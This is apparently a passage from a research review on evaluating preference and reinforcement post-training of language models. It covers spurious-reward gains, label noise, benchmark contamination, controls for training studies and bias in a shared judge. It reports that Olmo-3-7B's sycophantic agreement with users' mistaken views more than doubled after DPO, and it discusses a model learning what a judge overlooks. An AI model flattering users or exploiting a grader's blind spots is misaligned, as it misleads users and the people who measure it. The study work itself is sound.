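In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) give the strongest reason to doubt that a gain from training shows the labels are good. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a version of Qwen2.5 pretrained on extra mathematics, online with GRPO, and replaced the correct rewards with increasingly poor ones. The model scored 49.4 per cent on MATH-500 before training.

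| What earned a reward | Gain on MATH-500 (points) |
|---|---|
| Matching the correct reference answer | 29.1 |
| Matching the most common of 64 sampled answers | 27.1 |
| Matching a wrong answer that the model had often given | 24.1 |
| A coin toss | 21.4 |
| Putting any answer in a box | 13.8 |

A study that reported only the gain from wrong labels could have presented 24 points as proof of good data.

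The effect depended on the model. The general Qwen2.5 models also improved with wrong labels, but Llama and OLMo models mostly stayed flat or got worse with random and wrong rewards. The effect also depended on the test. On AIME 2024, random and wrong rewards each added 10.2 points to Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score, compared with 15.3 for correct ones. On AIME 2025, whose problems appeared after the model's training data was collected, all the weaker rewards changed the score by between −0.4 and +4.5 points, and correct labels had a clear advantage.

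Shao and colleagues traced part of the gain to Qwen2.5-Math-7B's tendency to write Python code in its answers. Before training, it did so in 65 per cent of them, although it could not run the code and had to predict the output. Those answers were right 60.9 per cent of the time, compared with 28.0 per cent for the others. Training with random rewards raised the share of answers with code to as much as 95.6 per cent. Making the model begin every answer with "Let's solve this using Python" raised its score by 15 points without any training, but the same sentence lowered Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's score by 21.6 points.

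The switch to code explains only part of the gain. If answers with code and answers without it had each stayed as accurate as before, the higher share of code would have added only about 10 points. The researchers mention less repetition as another habit that training can bring out. The general Qwen2.5-7B, by contrast, wrote code in 92 per cent of its answers but was more accurate without it, and 94 per cent of its gain came from problems on which it stopped writing code.

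The researchers think random rewards can strengthen a habit because of clipping, the rule in GRPO that limits how far a token's probability can move in one round, typically to within 20 per cent of its old value. Without clipping, the upward and downward pushes from random rewards should cancel out. Suppose a token had a probability of 0.85. If it falls below the lower limit of 0.68, only upward pushes still count. The upper limit would be 1.02, which no probability can reach, so upward pushes are never clipped. On average, tokens that were already likely become more likely. When the researchers removed clipping, random rewards no longer gave a reliable gain.

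The DPO loss has no such clipping, so this mechanism does not apply to prepared pairs. Training on pairs can still change the format of a model's answers or bring out a habit, regardless of how the pairs are labeled. In Lee and colleagues' experiment, for instance, a model improved slightly at mathematics even when the wrong answer in each pair was marked as chosen.

### Wrong labels that were right

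Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, examined the supposedly wrong labels that Shao and colleagues had used and found that 8 of a first sample of 20 were correct. Some problems had several valid answers but the reference listed only one, and in other cases the checker had failed to recognise an equivalent form. The researchers then had GPT-5 Pro list every valid answer to each problem and compared the labels with these lists, using GPT-5 to match answers that differed only in form. This check found that 16.4 per cent of the labels were correct, the figure given in Gupta and Joshi's survey, and removing them left 12,769 problems. A hand check of 100 of the GPT-5 judge's verdicts found no errors, although the first sample suggests that the original share of correct labels may have been higher.

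When trained on the cleaned set of wrong labels, Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored lower than the model trained on correct labels, by 9.0 points on MATH-500, 10.0 on AIME and 8.5 on AMC. It did no better than a model rewarded only for putting an answer in a box. In Shao and colleagues' results, wrong labels had beaten the box reward by 10 points, so the correct labels mixed in with them may well have caused that advantage.

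Zhu and Kang also let the models try each problem several times and counted it as solved if any attempt succeeded. The model trained on wrong labels beat the untrained model only when each had a single attempt. With more attempts, it fell behind by up to 6.1 points, while training on correct labels increased the number of problems the model could solve.

Zhu and Kang's paper does not refute Shao and colleagues' coin-toss result, because the two teams randomized rewards differently. Shao and colleagues rewarded half of all answers at random. Zhu and Kang gave each problem a random number as its reference answer and rewarded only answers that happened to match it, so nearly every answer failed. Their model ended 6.7 to 27.8 points below its starting score.

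Their second experiment is closer to what a developer faces. They took 600 examples from BIRD, a dataset for translating questions into database queries, and found annotation errors in 372 of them. They corrected these errors and trained the same five models, with 32 to 685 billion parameters, on the original and corrected versions. The models trained on the corrected version scored 5.7 to 12.1 points higher on a test that other researchers had corrected. The questions and training method were also the same, so the difference can be credited to the labels.

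### Test problems the model had seen

In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) offer another explanation for the gains from worthless rewards, that the test problems were in Qwen2.5's pretraining data. They gave models the first 60 per cent of each problem's text and measured the percentage of problems for which the model completed the rest word for word.

| Test | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
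|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 54.6 | 21.2 | 3.8 |
| AMC | 42.2 | 33.7 | 0 |
| AIME 2024 | 20.0 | 13.3 | 0 |
| AIME 2025 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| LiveMathBench (May 2025) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Qwen2.5-Math-7B also correctly answered 53.6 per cent of the truncated MATH-500 problems and 2 per cent of those from LiveMathBench, which came out after the model.

The Qwen team had tried to prevent this. It removed any training text that shared at least 13 tokens with a test item, in the same order, if those tokens made up at least 60 per cent of the shorter of the two. An exact copy of a problem meets both conditions unless the problem is very short, so the filter should have caught most copies. Wu and colleagues' results suggest that many got through, perhaps in reworded or reformatted pages.

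To test rewards on problems that no model could have seen, Wu and colleagues generated random arithmetic expressions of 5 or 10 steps. With correct rewards, Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved steadily and surpassed the best of 16 attempts by the untrained model. Random rewards made training unstable and gave no reliable gain, and reversed rewards quickly ruined the model. However, novelty is not the only difference between these problems and MATH-500. The answers were long decimals, and the researchers gave partial credit for being close, so a habit that helps with competition problems may not help with these.

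Other evidence is divided. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) identifies layers that appear to switch the model from reasoning to recalling an answer under such rewards. But Shao and colleagues report that Qwen2.5-Math-7B still solved benchmark problems after they changed the numbers, which a memorised answer cannot explain. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) argues that its own training problems were not contaminated, because none of the datasets is listed among the sources for Qwen2.5-Math. This is weak evidence, since a large web crawl can include a dataset that isn't listed separately.

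Memory and habit probably both contribute, but a developer does not need to know the proportions, because either cause makes a Qwen2.5 model's gain on MATH-500 weak evidence about the labels. Shao and colleagues warn in the 2026 revision of their abstract that such gains need not reflect a real improvement in capability. PCL-Reasoner-V1.5, also built on Qwen2.5, fits the pattern, with a much larger gain on AIME 2024 than on AIME 2025. Researchers still use these models so that their results can be compared with other studies. In *G3PO*, Pronesti, Miculescu and colleagues (2026) tested a new training method on mathematics with Qwen2.5-Math-7B and MATH because other studies had used them.

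### Controls for a training study

Each of these findings suggests a control.

1. A fair starting score. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that training should at least beat what the untrained model can do with a standard prompt. The base model Qwen2.5-7B started at about 5 per cent on MATH-500 in Lv and colleagues' noise experiment and at 41.6 in Shao and colleagues' work, while its developers report 49.8 on MATH with four worked examples in the prompt. A gain measured from 5 per cent consists largely of learning to answer in the right format.
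2. Shuffled labels. The developer keeps the same pairs and tosses a coin to decide which answer counts as chosen. Length, subject and style stay the same, and only the information in the labels disappears. A further run that orders the pairs by length alone shows whether the model could have gained from that shortcut.
3. A second model family. A signal that helps Qwen and does nothing for Llama or OLMo may only be bringing out something that Qwen already does.
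4. Fresh test problems. The problems should be newer than the pretraining data of every model in the study, or come from a generator.
5. Several training runs per condition, with different random seeds.
6. Tests of other skills, and tests with several attempts per problem.

For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the random rewards work as a shuffled-label control. Correct labels added 29.1 points and random ones added 21.4, so roughly 8 points come from the labels being correct. This subtraction is crude, because the effects of two causes need not add up, but it estimates the value of the labels much better than the full 29.1 points does.

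The fifth control requires the most compute. If DPO runs vary as much as Li found, a study needs about 20 runs per condition for an 80 per cent chance of detecting a true difference of two points. With five runs per condition, it can reliably detect only differences of about four points or more. Many gains from cleaner labels or better pairs are smaller than four points, and most studies compare just one run per condition.

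Testing other skills can show that a dataset which improves one skill harms another. When Lanchantin and colleagues trained a model only on chat requests, its win rate on AlpacaEval nearly doubled, but its accuracy on MATH-500 fell from 47.4 to 35.0 per cent. Such harm is not inevitable, since training only on mathematics slightly improved chat quality.

The two best comparisons are incomplete. Lanchantin and colleagues measured other skills but used only one model and did not test shuffled labels. Zhu and Kang compared original with corrected labels on several models, but only in online training. A study of prepared pairs that applied all six controls would need dozens of short runs, which is practical for small models.

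### Before and after the preference stage

Some developers publish results for individual stages of post-training. *Olmo 3* (2025), from the Allen Institute for AI, describes models that went through fine-tuning, then DPO on prepared pairs, then online training with verifiable rewards. When the team fine-tuned its model further on only the chosen answers from the pairs, every test score fell, but DPO on the same data raised performance. The average over ten tests was 72.9 after DPO and 74.1 after another 1,000 steps of online training. Online training worked better overall from the DPO model than from the fine-tuned one, though the two runs used different problems because the team filtered them by each starting model's pass rate.

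The experiment is good evidence for using a preference stage as a warm start, but it does not test verified labels, because the pairs came from delta learning, in which a stronger model writes the chosen answer and a weaker one writes the rejected answer. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) describes 125,000 such pairs in Olmo 3's data, with chosen answers written by Qwen3-32B and rejected answers by Qwen3-0.6B.

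The same paper found that Olmo-3-7B's rate of sycophantic agreement, in which a model goes along with a user's mistaken view, more than doubled after the DPO stage and stayed high through online training. Mathematics tests would not detect this side effect. Delta learning pairs alone produced a higher rate than pairs judged by a GPT model.

*Sequent-Prover* (2026) compares fine-tuning and DPO on formal reasoning problems that a program can check. The fine-tuned and DPO versions of its 4-billion-parameter model solved the same 7,213 problems at least once. The DPO version also solved 25 that the fine-tuned version never did, but missed 8 that the fine-tuned version solved. DPO improved consistency more. It raised the 27-billion-parameter model's rate of verified correct answers by 4.6 points, while the number of problems the model could solve at all grew by only 7. If this holds elsewhere,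 prepared preference pairs mainly make a model more dependable on problems it can already solve. This would fit how the pairs are made, since each requires at least one accepted answer.

The effect of a training stage also depends on what was wrong with the model beforehand. Fine-tuning had damaged the smaller of the two models in *CantoneseLLM v2* (2026). That model left out its reasoning in 64.5 per cent of answers, compared with 13.2 per cent for the larger one. DPO on pairs of responses that differed in their reasoning but not in their final answers restored the reasoning in both models. It also recovered part of the smaller model's lost test scores but hardly changed the larger one's scores. These results do not show whether the answers in the pairs were correct.

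Chang and colleagues fine-tuned a model on 9 million examples, then put it through seven stages of reinforcement learning, with no offline preference training. They compared each stage with the checkpoint it started from. Online training on reasoning raised the score on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, from 68.2 to 73.5 per cent. It lowered the score on AIME 2025 from 90.8 to 88.0 and on AIME 2026 from 90.0 to 87.4, each a drop of less than one problem out of 30. The fine-tuned model was already strong at mathematics from imitating prepared solutions.

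Their search for leaked test problems also supports using fresh tests. They found 58 training examples that matched problems in their mathematics and science tests, and most were copies of AIME 2024 problems. These came from public datasets that other developers also use.

In current recipes, prepared pairs most often serve as a warm start. *Limite 1B* (2026) distills from a larger model, runs a single pass of offline DPO, and then alternates reinforcement learning with fine-tuning. Thomson also places DPO before online training. *Sequent-Prover* stops after DPO, and *EngGPT2* (2026) averages saved versions of the model after its preference stage. None of these stage-by-stage results compares verified pairs with the same pairs under randomly assigned labels, so they show what the stage contributes but not how much of that comes from its labels.

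### The same test for factuality

Factuality studies have an additional problem when, as with F-DPO, the same judge labels the pairs and grades the trained model. Let $b$ be the amount by which a judge overstates factual precision. Then

$$\text{measured gain} = \text{true gain} + (b_{\text{after}} - b_{\text{before}}).$$

A constant bias cancels out. The danger is a bias that grows because the model has learned what the judge overlooks.

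Comparing a judge's scores with human checks before and after training shows whether the judge inflates the measured gain. For Tian and colleagues' biographies, FActScore was 9 points too high before training and 7 points too high after it, so the true gain was 27 points, slightly more than the measured 25. Using the same judge for training and evaluation therefore did not inflate the gain here. A correlation between the judge and human raters, such as the one Chaduvula and colleagues report, cannot replace this comparison, because it can stay high even if the judge overrates every answer from the trained model by the same amount.

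The controls for reasoning need some changes. Training on shuffled pairs shows how much of the gain comes from shorter or more cautious answers. Fresh questions should be about people and events that don't appear in any training prompt. A second judge helps only if it uses different evidence and makes different mistakes from the first, so a fixed answer key or human checking is safer. The study should also count correct claims and refusals.

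People can confirm a large effect by checking a fairly small amount of text. If they judge 400 claims the model made before training and 400 it made after, and about 80 per cent are right, the difference has a margin of error of roughly 5.5 points. Claims from the same answer tend to be right or wrong together, which widens the margin. A check of that size would confirm a gain like the one Tian and colleagues found, but it could not distinguish a gain of three points from none.
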